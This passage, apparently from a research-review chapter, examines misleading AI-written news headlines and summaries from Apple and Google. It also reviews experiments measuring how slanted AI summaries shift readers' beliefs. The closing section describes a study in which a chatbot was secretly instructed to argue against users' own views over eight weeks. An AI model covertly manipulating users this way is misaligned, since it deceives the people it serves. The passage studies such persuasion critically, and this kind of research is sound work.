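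*Bias in Language Models* (2025) found that standard "trick tests" of bias, which examine how a model predicts the next word, did not predict bias in longer, more realistic writing such as bedtime stories. This is less of a concern for AI Forensics' test, which gave the model the job it does on phones. Of the two results, the ethnicity one is more likely to carry over to real use, because it does not depend on ambiguity. The audit covers an older model, and Apple has since announced a third generation that includes a new one for phones.

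### Conspiracy theories as one side of a debate

A summary can frame a topic using only supported claims. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, researchers at the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center on automated decision-making, studied this kind of framing in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026), which describes searches on two theories. One theory holds that aircraft trails, which believers call "chemtrails", are part of secret programs to modify the weather. The other holds that the "15-minute city", an ordinary planning idea that people should live close to shops and services, is a plot to monitor and confine residents.

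For *Conspiracy Theories on Google* (Parker, 2026), researchers wrote 65 queries about chemtrails and 53 about 15-minute cities. Some were neutral, such as "15-minute cities", and others used believers' vocabulary taken from forums and Reddit, such as "15 minute city segregation". A program ran all the queries from Sydney twice a day from January 14 to 20, 2026, and collected 1,629 results pages and 1,342 AI texts. The researchers drew 80 of these texts at random and coded whether each one ignored, mentioned, debunked or promoted the conspiracy theory.

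None of the chemtrails overviews in the sample promoted the theory, and queries in believers' language more often got an attempt at debunking. Five of the 40 overviews about 15-minute cities (12.5%) presented the conspiracy theory as one side of a legitimate debate. With so few overviews, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 26%. The range may be even wider, because the program repeated each query up to 14 times and some overviews may be near-copies.

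One of the team's examples came from the query "15 minute cities versus smart cities control". The overview explained the planning terms, then added that critics focus their backlash on control, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". Critics do say this, so a claim checker would find support for it, but the overview omitted that there is no evidence of a plan to control anyone. Other overviews both promoted and debunked the theory that such a plan exists, often debunking it only by calling it misinformation.

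The sources can have the same gap. Parker reports that 46 sets of results on chemtrails linked to a 2012 question on the European Parliament's website that listed the theory's main themes. The answer refuting them was behind an easily missed link. A model that summarised only the question page could be faithful to it and still leave out the refutation.

A Google spokesperson told The Conversation, which first published the researchers' article, that overviews, like ordinary search, aim to "match content from the web to the words in your query". This matching is part of the problem, because a suspicious query then retrieves suspicious pages. Kasianenko and colleagues argue that the chemtrails results prove that Google can build guardrails and should extend them to newer theories. Findings from an earlier stage of the project suggest that the guardrails are less dependable. Bruns (2025), in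 notes on the conference talk *How Google Search and AI Overviews Respond to Query Variations*, recorded that overviews about chemtrails usually contained no explicit pushback. Google may have improved the overviews by January, or the team may have judged them differently.

Guardrails may also be harder to build for 15-minute cities than for chemtrails. A model can draw on decades of published refutations of the chemtrail theory, which has little in its favor. But people have ordinary objections to 15-minute cities, such as the cost or new limits on traffic, and an overview that dismissed every critic as a conspiracy theorist would also be incomplete.

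## Checking AI-written headlines against the article

An overview about 15-minute cities can report what critics fear and add that there is no evidence for it, but a headline usually has room for only one of these. Many of the headlines that Google's AI has written for its Discover feed are about four words long, so checking methods that work on a summary with thirteen claims need some changes before they work on a headline.

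### What a few words leave out

Dropping a short word or phrase such as "not", "may", "if" or "police say" can change what a reader believes. Suppose a local paper's headline is "Hospital may close ward if funding falls, says union". A four-word version might be "Hospital to close ward", which loses the doubt, the condition and the source. Unlike a headline, an 80-word summary that began the same way could still supply the condition in its second sentence.

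A single mistake also matters more in a headline. An overview with one wrong claim among 13 can still be mostly accurate, but a headline often makes only one claim, so one error can make the whole headline wrong. It therefore makes more sense to count the headlines that fail the check than to calculate the percentage of each one that is accurate.

Newspaper staff are short of space too, but they can put a doubtful phrase in quotation marks or choose another angle if the main point won't fit. They also allow themselves more words. In the pairs that reporters have published, the original headlines have 10 to 30 words, while Google's replacements have four to seven. Some of the errors may come from the length Google chose, and a good human editor might also struggle to be fair in four words.

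### Five kinds of error

The table gives one example of each common error.

| Error | What the publisher had reported | AI version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversal | The opposite of the AI version | "US reverses foreign drone ban" |
| Lost condition | One AMD graphics card outsold Nvidia's whole RTX 50 series at one German retailer | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" |
| False certainty | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest | "Netanyahu arrested" |
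| Wrong subject | News of an Anker power bank with a retractable cable | A headline about another product |
| Merged stories | Amazon shipped a graphics card to someone who had cancelled the order | "Free GPU & Amazon Scams" |

Reversals are the easiest errors to catch because the article plainly contradicts the headline. In a milder case, the technology site 9to5Google advised readers, "Don't buy a Qi2 25W wireless charger hoping for faster speeds", because the newer chargers rarely make much difference. 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’* reports that Discover's headline was "Qi2 slows older Pixels", which presented the lack of a benefit as a harm.

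A headline can also lose a negation without becoming false. A writer at The Verge tried an AI tool that promises to help people cheat on everything, and reported that it "didn't help me cheat on anything". Google shortened the headline in its search results to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool". The short version makes no claim, so a checker who splits text into atomic claims would find nothing to check. But heise online's *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI* (2026) points out that the criticism now sounded more like marketing for the product.

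The AMD headline is harder to classify as false, because the card did top Nvidia's in one respect. The original headline, given in The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed*, specified sales, the rival products and the shop. The same article includes a clear case of false certainty. Ars Technica had warned that Valve's Steam Machine, a gaming computer, looks like a console but would not be priced like one. Discover's version was "Steam Machine price revealed".

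Merging is a particular risk for products that condense several texts at once, such as Discover's topic headlines and the iPhone summaries. 9to5Google found nothing about scams in the Amazon article, but another article in the same group might have mentioned them. An editor who compares the headline with only one article can't tell whether the model merged two stories or invented a detail.

Some bad headlines don't fit any of the five types. "Schedule 1 farming backup" was Discover's headline for a story about a game developer's plan in case the online store Steam rejected the game. It is too obscure to mislead many people. Whether "BG3 players exploit children" misleads depends on the reader. PC Gamer's *Google's toying with nonsense AI-made headlines on articles like ours* describes how players of the video game Baldur's Gate 3 built an army of unkillable children. Fans would recognise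 the abbreviation, but other people might think the story was about a crime.

Reporters collected these pairs because they were bad, and several of the reporters worked for the affected sites. The pairs therefore show what can go wrong, but not how often.

### Apple's summaries of news alerts

In December 2024, some iPhone owners received a false notification, with the BBC's logo, that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Apple's software may have combined two alerts or named the wrong victim of a real shooting. The BBC complained to Apple. Willison (2024), who writes a blog about language models, recorded the Netanyahu error in the same week and argued that a person should review any headline summary written by a model.

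Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two later false alerts with the BBC's logo. One said that Luke Littler had won the final of the world darts championship before the match took place. The other said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

Apple suspended the news summaries in January 2025. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, said the episode showed the dangers of rushing out new features, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. MacRumors reported that the suspension also covered entertainment apps. Summaries continued for other apps, but now in italics to distinguish them from ordinary alerts.

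News summaries returned in iOS 26 in the fall of 2025. Users now chose separately whether to turn on summaries for news and entertainment apps, messaging and social apps, and all other apps. Anyone who turned them on for news saw a red notice that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines", according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*.

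Apple gave few details of what else it had changed. The best public evidence of improvement is one writer's experience. In 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*, Ryan Christoffel recalls seeing about one inaccurate summary a week across all apps under iOS 18 and none since the feature returned. Christoffel also found no reports of new controversies, even though many more people now owned a phone that could run the feature. So blatant errors like the Mangione alert have probably become rarer. The evidence is much weaker for subtler errors, because a summary that drops a condition looks normal to anyone who doesn't open the alert.

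Apple has since released iOS 27 and announced a newer model for phones, so neither Christoffel's experience nor the AI Forensics audit is a good guide to how often the summaries are wrong now.

### Google's headlines in Discover and Search

Google tested AI summaries in Discover in mid-2025, and in October it introduced short previews of trending topics in the United States, South Korea and India. In *New AI-powered features help you connect with web content* (2025), Google said it had found in testing that the previews made it easier to catch up on stories from many publishers.

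The dispute over headlines began in early December, when The Verge noticed that AI versions had replaced publishers' own. Google called this a "small UI experiment" (Android Authority, 2025), meaning a test of the app's layout, and said the new design changed "the placement of existing headlines". That is hard to reconcile with the headline "Steam Machine price revealed", which Ars Technica had not written.

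Google seemed for a while to be backing away from replacing news headlines with AI-written ones. Then in January 2026 it told The Verge that the AI headlines were now a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction" (Hollister, 2026, *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*).

Google's other defence, that each headline covers several sites, could explain some of the merged stories. A fair headline for five sites' stories may include a fact that the first site left out. But this defence doesn't excuse the Steam Machine headline unless one of the sites had found out the price.

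Google's appeal to user satisfaction is weaker, because it gave no figures and satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy. A person who reads "Steam Machine price revealed" and scrolls on won't find out that it was wrong, and may be satisfied. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people were equally satisfied with Google whether or not they saw AI overviews, so satisfaction ratings may miss even large changes in what people read.

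Publishers objected that Google was breaking its own rules. Google tells sites that want to appear in Discover to avoid misleading headlines, and PC Gamer gives "release date revealed", on a story that doesn't reveal one, as an example of wording that can make a site lose its ranking. Hollister compared Google to a bookstore that replaces the covers of the books on display. The objections matter more because publishers depend on Discover. An analysis of more than 400 publishers found that Discover's share of their visits from Google had risen from 37% to about 68%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It’s Testing Them In Search*.

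In March 2026, The Verge reported that Google was also replacing headlines in ordinary search results, including the one about the cheating tool. A story about Microsoft's new branding for its Copilot assistant appeared under the headline "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again", which Google had substituted for the publisher's own. Google also rewrote titles from sites that don't publish news.

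Google has altered titles in search results for years. According to Search Engine Journal, an analysis of more than 80,000 page titles found that Google had changed 61% of them, and a follow-up put the figure at 76%. But Google's rules picked text already on the page, such as a second title, while the Copilot headline contained a phrase that appeared nowhere in the article.

Google's spokespeople called the search test "small and narrow", according to TechRepublic's *Google’s AI Is Rewriting Headlines*. Search Engine Journal notes that Google had described the Discover headlines similarly about a month before calling them a feature, which is a reason to doubt the word "small". But 9to5Google reported that Google was more specific this time, promising that any launch based on the test would not use a generative model.

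### Whose mistake it appears to be

A reader who notices that a headline is wrong still has to work out who wrote it. In Discover, the card for a trending topic shows up to three publishers' icons at the top, with text such as "Android Authority +11", and a picture from the first publisher. Android Authority explains that tapping the picture opens that publisher's article, while tapping the headline opens an AI summary. Readers had to tap "See more" to see the notice that AI wrote the text. Someone who taps the picture and finds that the article doesn't match the headline could easily conclude that the publisher lied to get a click.

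The problem was worse with the iPhone alerts, which had the BBC's logo and seemed to come from its own app. In the search test, Google did not indicate anywhere that it had changed a headline, and it seems to have shown the new headlines to only some people. When heise online searched from Germany on March 22, 2026, two of the affected articles appeared under their original headlines. An editor who checks how a story looks in search may therefore see the original headline while some readers see Google's.

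Publishers fear that these errors will make readers trust them less. Louisa Frahm, who runs search strategy at the sports broadcaster ESPN, made this argument on LinkedIn. Neither Frahm nor the other critics cite a survey or experiment that measured whom readers blame. The layout makes the fear reasonable, but the size of any loss of trust is unknown.

### A test for a single headline

An editor can test a headline by writing down what a reader would infer from it alone, then checking whether the article supports each inference. It works best if someone who hasn't read the article writes the inferences, because the editor already knows the story and will unknowingly fill in a condition the headline leaves out.

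Take "AMD GPU tops Nvidia". A GPU is the chip in a graphics card, and AMD and Nvidia are rival makers. A colleague who sees only those four words might write:

1. An AMD card is better than Nvidia's, probably faster.
2. This is true in general, not just in one place.

The original headline is enough to check both inferences. It was about sales, so it doesn't support the first, and it concerned one German retailer, so it doesn't support the second. The AI-written headline therefore fails, but a checker looking for a matching passage might pass it after finding that the AMD card had beaten Nvidia's.

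The editor can then use the failed inferences to write a better headline. From the eight-word "AMD card outsells Nvidia's latest at German retailer", a new colleague would probably infer, correctly, that the story is about sales at one shop. If the design allows only four words, "AMD wins German sales" would fix the first failed inference but not the second, since it suggests sales across the whole country. In that case the honest choice may be a different angle or no headline.

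The test also works on headlines that make no claim. Many people would infer from the headline "'Cheat on everything' AI tool" that the article introduces a working product, but the article reported that the tool didn't work.

Readers can infer different things from the same headline, as the Baldur's Gate example shows, so it helps to ask two or three people, including someone who doesn't follow the subject. For a Discover topic, an editor should test the headline against the article that the picture opens, then against the rest of the group. If only the fifth article supports the inference, the headline isn't invented, but it still misrepresents the publisher named first. Editors should apply the same test to headlines that people write, since some of them contradict their own stories, as Pixel Envy notes.

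### Five models and a false claim about Springfield

Tests on a fixed set of articles can give a failure rate, which the published pairs can't. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) used Donald Trump's false claim in a September 2024 presidential debate that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. A moderator corrected the claim during the debate.

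The researchers collected 14 news articles from the next two days, each from a different outlet. The outlets included Fox, Reuters, Russia Today, Ohio newspapers and The Haitian Times. Five models wrote headlines from the full text of each article, using 12 versions of the instruction. Some versions asked for a "clear, unbiased" or "factual, informative" headline, and others asked only for a headline. The researchers also tried Grok but left it out because its headlines rarely made sense.

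The results fall into three groups. Some explicitly correct the claim by calling it false. Others correct it implicitly by casting doubt on it, as in "Ohio Leaders Deny Claims of Haitian Migrants Eating Pets". The rest don't correct it, as in "Trump Renews Claim Haitian Migrants in Ohio Are Eating Pets".

| Model | Explicit correction | Implicit correction | No correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
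| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 30.8% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65.8% | 20.4% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0% | 32.4% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3% | 30.5% | 23.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.2% | 27.0% | 24.8% |

Overall, 18.5% of the headlines had no correction. The share that would mislead someone is probably lower, because the 18.5% includes headlines that don't repeat the claim. One of these, for an article about a different city, was "Findlay Mayor Says City Managing Growing Haitian Population Amid Springfield Controversy", which had nothing to correct.

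The human headlines were no better by this measure. The paper lists all 14, and at least four (29%) have no correction. Two of these are local headlines that don't mention the pets. The other two, from Fox and Russia Today, attribute the claim to Trump or his running mate without saying it is false. With only 14 headlines, the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that these models left out corrections more often than the journalists did.

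The differences between models need caution too. Two of the researchers labelled 120 of the AI headlines by hand and agreed well (average kappa 0.80). A keyword-matching program then labelled the full set, but it matched the human labels only 79% of the time. With that much error, the one-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude is meaningless, though the gap of about ten points between those two and the bottom two models is more likely to be real.

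The models changed the emphasis by mentioning that the people were Haitian far more often than the original headlines did, by 58 to 69 percentage points depending on the model. This makes a headline more exact, since the rumour was about Haitians, but it also ties Haitians more closely to the rumour. The Columbus Dispatch's headline was "Springfield Haitians, other residents respond to being at center of immigration debate". One model replaced it with "Trump's Unsubstantiated Claims About Haitian Immigrants Spark Controversy in Springfield". The new headline makes clear that the claims are unsubstantiated, but it shifts the focus from the residents' response to Trump and the controversy over his claims about Haitian immigrants.

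The task was easier than the one Google's system faces, because the models had the whole article and could use ten words or more, and most of the articles called the claim false. Some models may also have learned about this famous falsehood in training. A harder test would use a false claim made that morning, in an article that quotes it without comment.

### When a model judges the headline

No newsroom or platform can have someone read every headline, so the obvious next step is to have a model do it. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tests whether a model's verdict depends on the event or on the headline's wording.

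Researchers wrote five headlines for each of 60 events, half real and half invented. One headline was neutral, and the others used a negative verb, emotional wording with an approximate number, a positive angle or the passive voice. Four Chinese models (DeepSeek, MiMo, Dots and LongCat) rated from 1 to 5 how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was. The researchers repeated each rating five times.

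The emotional headlines raised severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points compared with the neutral ones, and the positive headlines lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52 points. Headlines with a negative verb were also rated more misleading, but that isn't clearly an error, since a loaded headline may deserve a worse score. Ratings from twenty people who judged headlines for the real events shifted in the same direction.

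Even the severity result is partly reasonable, because a model that sees only a headline has no other evidence about the event, and an alarming headline suggests that it was worse. When the models also had the article, the shift in severity shrank by 54% for MiMo, 64% for LongCat, 75% for DeepSeek and 80% for Dots. Reading the article helped the people in Carcioppolo's experiments by a similar proportion.

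Some of the effect remained in both cases, and here it is a real bias, because the headline still moved the model's rating even though the model had the facts. If the reductions apply equally to the emotional headlines, the remaining shift would be about 0.2 to 0.35 of a point on the five-point scale. Zhou and Zhang give no margins of error for these shifts. The emotional headlines changed both the wording and the number, so it isn't clear which had more effect. The results may not carry over to English or to other models.

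An automated check should therefore at least give the model the article as well as the headline. A system that judges headlines alone would tend to rate calm but false ones as harmless, such as "Steam Machine price revealed", which has no emotional words.

A more careful design would copy the editor's test and keep the headline and article apart. One model would read only the headline and list what a reader would infer from it. Another would read only the article and answer neutral questions based on that list, such as "Has Valve announced a price?" The program would then compare the answers with the inferences. Because the second model would not see the headline, the headline's wording would be less likely to influence the verdict. Neither Raman's team nor Zhou and Zhang tested this design, and it needs at least two model calls for every headline.

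An easier safeguard is to ask the checker twice how serious the event in the article is, once with the real headline and once with a neutral version. If the rating changes, the wording has influenced the checker, and a person should look at the headline. That person should read the article first, because the 20 people in Zhou and Zhang's study were also swayed by a headline on its own.

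## Testing what AI summaries do to beliefs

A slanted summary does harm only if it leaves people with a belief they wouldn't otherwise have held. Some readers distrust the summary, some soon forget it, and some hold views too firm for it to change. Comparing a summary with its source can't show how it affects readers, so researchers have to give people summaries and ask them what they think.

### Separating the wording from the place

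Researchers could test how an AI summary of the invented school trial, in which pupils slept longer but attendance stayed the same, affects support for later school hours. They could recruit several thousand people and randomly assign each to one of six groups. One group would see a page of search results with no summary. Two would see the same page with a slanted summary, which mentions the sleep but not the attendance, at the top for one group and halfway down for the other. Two more would see a balanced summary, which mentions both, in the same two places. The last group would read the newspaper article. Everyone would then answer the same questions.

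Because chance decides who sees what, each comparison answers its own question.

| Groups compared | Question the comparison answers |
| --- | --- |
| Slanted summary at the top, no summary | How far does this summary move beliefs in total? |
| Slanted summary at the top, same summary halfway down | How much of that comes from its place on the page? |
| Slanted summary at the top, balanced summary at the top | How much comes from the slant? |
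| Balanced summary at the top, no summary | What does an accurate summary do? |
| Either summary, the full article | Do people who read only the summary end up with different beliefs from people who read the source? |

The slant comparison works only if both summaries have the same length and layout.

The article group matters because a change in belief isn't harmful in itself. Someone who had never heard of the trial ought to think a little better of late starts after learning about the extra sleep. A summary misleads people to the extent that it leaves them with beliefs the full article would not have given them.

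Researchers should ask the questions right after the reading and again some weeks later. Most shifts in belief fade, but the sensational health headlines that Zhou's team tested in China became more believable over time.

Researchers can also ask people for their views before the reading. Comparing each person's answers before and after makes small shifts easier to detect, but it also tips people off about the purpose of the study. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, which repeats an earlier experiment on slanted search rankings, describes a before-and-after design. The researchers asked whether people had strong beliefs about artificial intelligence and admitted only those who said no. That is a sensible way to find an effect if there is one, but the result applies only to people who haven't made up their minds.

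Small effects need large groups. As a rule of thumb, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if each group has about

n = 16 / d²

people. For d = 0.2 that is 400 people per group, and for d = 0.1 it is 1,600, or nearly 10,000 people for the six groups above. None of the experiments that follow is that large, and none has all six groups.

### Mock search pages on four health topics

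Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to this design, reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. (This is a different Xu from the one who audited Google's overviews.) In April 2025 they recruited 2,004 American adults, matched to the population by age, sex and political affiliation, and showed each person a mock search page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food.

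Every page had four results that stressed benefits, four that stressed harms and four neutral ones, in random order. A control group of 396 people saw only these. The other four groups, of about 400 people each, also saw a summary of about 100 words in the style of a Google overview, at either the top or the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from the same results, instructed to highlight only the benefits or only the harms. The summary on the benefits of raw milk covered digestion, allergies, immunity and nutrition, but didn't mention that raw milk can contain dangerous bacteria.

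People then rated the product or practice on three six-point scales (bad to good, harmful to beneficial, foolish to wise), which the researchers averaged into one attitude score. They also rated how likely they were to use it and whether they supported a policy on it, such as restricting sales of raw milk. The table gives the effect sizes, where positive numbers are shifts in the direction of the summary and "ns" marks differences that were not statistically significant.

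| Outcome | Benefits summary against none | Harms summary against none | Benefits summary, top against middle | Harms summary, top against middle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 (ns) | 0.17 |
| Intention to use | 0.09 (ns) | 0.21 | 0.08 (ns) | 0.11 (ns) |
| Policy support | 0.04 (ns) | 0.23 | −0.02 (ns) | 0.07 (ns) |

Summaries about benefits and summaries about harms each shifted attitudes by about 0.4 of a point on the six-point scale, in opposite directions. With a summary at the top, people who read about benefits averaged 3.89 and people who read about harms averaged 2.92, almost a full point apart, although the search results below were equally balanced. A company that could choose the summary's stance would therefore have more influence than it would seem from either effect alone.

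The paper's abstract reports that summaries also moved intentions and policy support. In the table, only the harms summaries clearly did. The researchers used a joint test, which asks whether the benefits, harms and control groups differ at all, and the harms group alone can produce a positive answer. Still, when they tested whether the two kinds of summary differed in strength, the difference could have been chance, so this is weak evidence that warnings persuade better than praise. (The team presumably reversed the policy scores before analysing them. The paper describes a higher score as more support for restrictions, yet the people who had read about harms scored lowest.)

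Having a summary on the page mattered more than where it was placed. Going by the group averages, a benefits summary moved attitudes by 0.31 points when it was in the middle of the page and 0.46 when it was at the top. A harms summary moved them by 0.26 and 0.51. A summary in the middle therefore had between half and two-thirds of the effect of one at the top. Averaged across the two stances, placing the summary at the top added about 0.2 points, with a plausible range from about 0.05 to 0.35. The gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

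The team planned its groups to detect effects of 0.2, but most of the placement effects in the table are about half that size. An experiment of this size would usually miss real effects that small, so the results don't show that placement works for warnings and not for praise, or that it never affects intentions.

### Who moved, and what the experiment can't show

Benefits summaries had more influence on people who said they knew little about the topic. Each extra point of familiarity, on a six-point scale, reduced the shift in attitude by 0.19 points. Familiarity made no clear difference to the effect of harms summaries. Each extra point of general trust in AI added 0.25 points to the effect of benefits summaries on attitudes. Trust also strengthened the effect of harms summaries on intentions and policy support, but not on attitudes.

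The researchers asked about familiarity and trust after people had seen the page. Someone who has just read a summary about raw milk may feel better informed about it, and someone who has just agreed with an AI summary may report more trust in AI. The direction of both patterns is plausible, but some of the link between trust and persuasion may exist because being persuaded raised people's trust.

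About a fifth of the participants answered incorrectly when the researchers asked whether the page had contained an AI summary. The main results held when the researchers excluded these participants. Their mistakes fit the browser experiment by Agarwal and Sen, in which hardly anyone noticed that overviews were missing.

The most serious limitation is that the researchers asked for one-sided summaries. A typical overview about fluoride would mention both cavities and possible risks. The experiment included no balanced summary, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from the slant or how large the effect of an ordinary overview would be. The effect sizes of 0.25 and 0.27 are estimates for summaries that leave out one side completely.

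The experiment also doesn't show that it mattered whether an AI wrote the summary. The model built each summary from the results on the page, so people met one side's claims twice and the other side's once. A magazine's search result that repeated the same points might have worked as well. The researchers argue that extra reading can't explain the effect, because reading times didn't differ significantly among the five groups. But that test isn't very sensitive. When the four summary groups are pooled, people in them spent about 99 seconds on the page, compared with 86 in the control group, and a gap that size is unlikely to be chance. They probably did read more, and the extra text favored one side.

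Nobody in the experiment had searched for anything. The results weren't clickable, and the sources had invented names, such as "factcenter", so readers couldn't judge them by reputation. People who want to know whether to give their child raw milk might read more carefully and compare sources, or might read the first two lines and leave, so the effect could be larger or smaller in real use. The researchers also asked all their questions straight away, so they couldn't see whether the shift lasted.

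### When people have to read everything

Order had a stronger effect in a shopping experiment. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 Americans judge a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, using material from Amazon. For each product, people read the seller's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. After each step, they rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend, on five-point scales.

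The researchers made positive and negative summaries of the same product by editing Amazon's own summary and flipping its judgments, so that a camera's "fast" autofocus became "slow". The positive reviews had four or five stars and the negative ones had one or two. People saw every combination of summary and reviews, including a positive summary with negative reviews.

In the paper's statistical model, a summary moved people's feelings about 0.9 points in its direction when it came before the reviews and about 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews moved feelings by about the same amount whether they came first or second. When the two disagreed, people sided with the reviews, and 46.2% of ratings didn't change after the summary, compared with 22.5% after the reviews.

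The drop from 0.9 to 0.4 doesn't by itself show that order biases people. Someone who has just read four reviews has less to learn from a summary of reviews, so their rating should change less. To show bias, researchers would have to compare the final ratings of people who had read the same texts in different orders, but this analysis compares only how much ratings changed at each step. Xu, Dash and colleagues compared final attitudes, so their smaller placement effect is the better estimate.

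Negative summaries shifted opinions much more than positive ones. When the summary came first, the estimated shift was about 1.5 points for a negative summary and 0.3 for a positive one. Part of the reason may be that sellers' descriptions are flattering. If people already liked the camera, a positive summary had less room to raise their opinion than a negative one had to lower it.

Participants also misjudged what had influenced them. After each product, they ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness, and usually put the reviews first. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had moved their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in about 5% of cases. A survey that asks people whether AI summaries affect their opinions will therefore probably underestimate the effect.

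The flipped summaries make the setup a little artificial. A real summary of one-star reviews wouldn't normally praise the product, which may have led some participants to stop trusting the summaries. Wang and colleagues also studied products that people can judge from a list of features. Opinions of a novel or a restaurant may depend more on who wrote the review.

### Keeping the place and changing the words

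Unlike these two experiments, *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries that a model had written without instructions to take a side. The researchers asked GPT-4o, in the role of a historian and teacher, to summarise the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and a series of American student protests in 1968 that led to the first ethnic studies departments. They also produced liberal and conservative versions of each summary by giving the model political opinions to adopt. All the texts were factually accurate.

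The 1,912 participants read about both events, either in one of these three versions or in Wikipedia's. They then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text | Average opinion | Effect size against Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
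| GPT-4o, liberal version | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative version | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved people's average stance by a tenth of a point, even though a claim checker would have passed every one of these texts. The paper describes this as a shift from a moderate stance to one that leans somewhat liberal, which overstates the change, because the two averages just fall on either side of 3.5.

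The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it can't show whether GPT-4o moved people to the left or Wikipedia moved them to the right. For someone who has switched from Wikipedia to AI summaries, the difference between the two is the relevant measure. The experiment doesn't show which text is fairer.

The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, while the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives. The researchers suggest the model may have written a less convincing conservative text because the instruction went against its own leaning.

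Karell expected to find no effect. In PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Karell attributes the effect to the obscurity of the events and thinks summaries of the September 11 attacks probably would not have changed anyone's opinion. This agrees with the familiarity result for raw milk and the other health topics, and suggests that summaries matter most on subjects where readers cannot notice a slant.

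The main evidence comparing summaries with the text they replace is the shopping test by Alessa's team, described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* Seventy people read either original customer reviews of products such as headsets and radios or a model's summaries of those reviews. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading a review.

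The published paper, Alessa and colleagues' *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), calls this a 32% increase, but it is an increase of 32 percentage points. In relative terms, people were about 60% more likely to buy. The researchers deliberately chose summaries with extreme changes of tone, such as from negative to positive. Such reversals were rare in their own counts, so the 32 points estimate the effect of the worst summaries. If one summary in a hundred were that bad and the others were harmless, the average effect would be about a third of a percentage point.

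A summary can also change what people think other people believe. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 144 people simulated discussion threads with either a written summary of the arguments or the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. According to Wang and colleagues, the written summaries led people to see polarized threads as balanced, while the percentages pushed people towards the majority view.

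### Detail and confidence

Summaries can also differ in tone, even when they have the same position on the page and the same stance. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested two features of tone and content on 304 Americans. Each person judged claims about facts, such as where the 2016 Olympics took place, and matters of opinion. For each one, they set a slider between 0% (certainly false, or complete disagreement) and 100%, read an AI answer, and set the slider again. The slider couldn't be set to 50%, so everyone had to take a side.

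The answers gave little or much detail (facts, statistics and named sources) in a hesitant, moderately confident or highly confident tone. The researchers measured how often people switched sides and how far they moved the slider towards the AI's position. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Highly confident answers also led people to move the slider, but fewer switched sides.

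A summary that drops the word "may" might therefore fail to persuade people who disagree, but it could still strengthen the views of those who already agree. The result for detail is more troubling, because naming a source makes an answer more detailed whether or not the source supports it. Since readers rarely open the links in an overview, most would never find out that a source didn't support the answer.

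The experiment had no control group that set the slider twice without reading an answer. This is a minor problem for comparing kinds of answer, since the procedure was the same for all of them, but it means the total movement includes some changes people would have made anyway. A surprising number of people also moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread which side it was on.

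### Three weeks later

All of these experiments questioned people within minutes. A side test in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gives a better indication of how long a shift lasts. The researchers built their own chatbot and paid people to discuss social media with it. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed either to present social media in a positive light or to give a balanced account of its pros and cons. The search experiment lacked this comparison between slanted and balanced wording.

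The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, the unit of d. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, about 60% as large. If the effect of a one-sided search summary faded at the same rate, the roughly 0.25 that Xu, Dash and colleagues measured would fall to about 0.15 after three weeks. That is only a guess, because a conversation takes more effort than reading a paragraph, and people may remember it better.

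### Eight weeks of covert persuasion against one conversation

The main experiment in the same paper limits how far such numbers apply outside a study. The researchers recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them four weeks to get used to the chatbot. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight more weeks. In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's own view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

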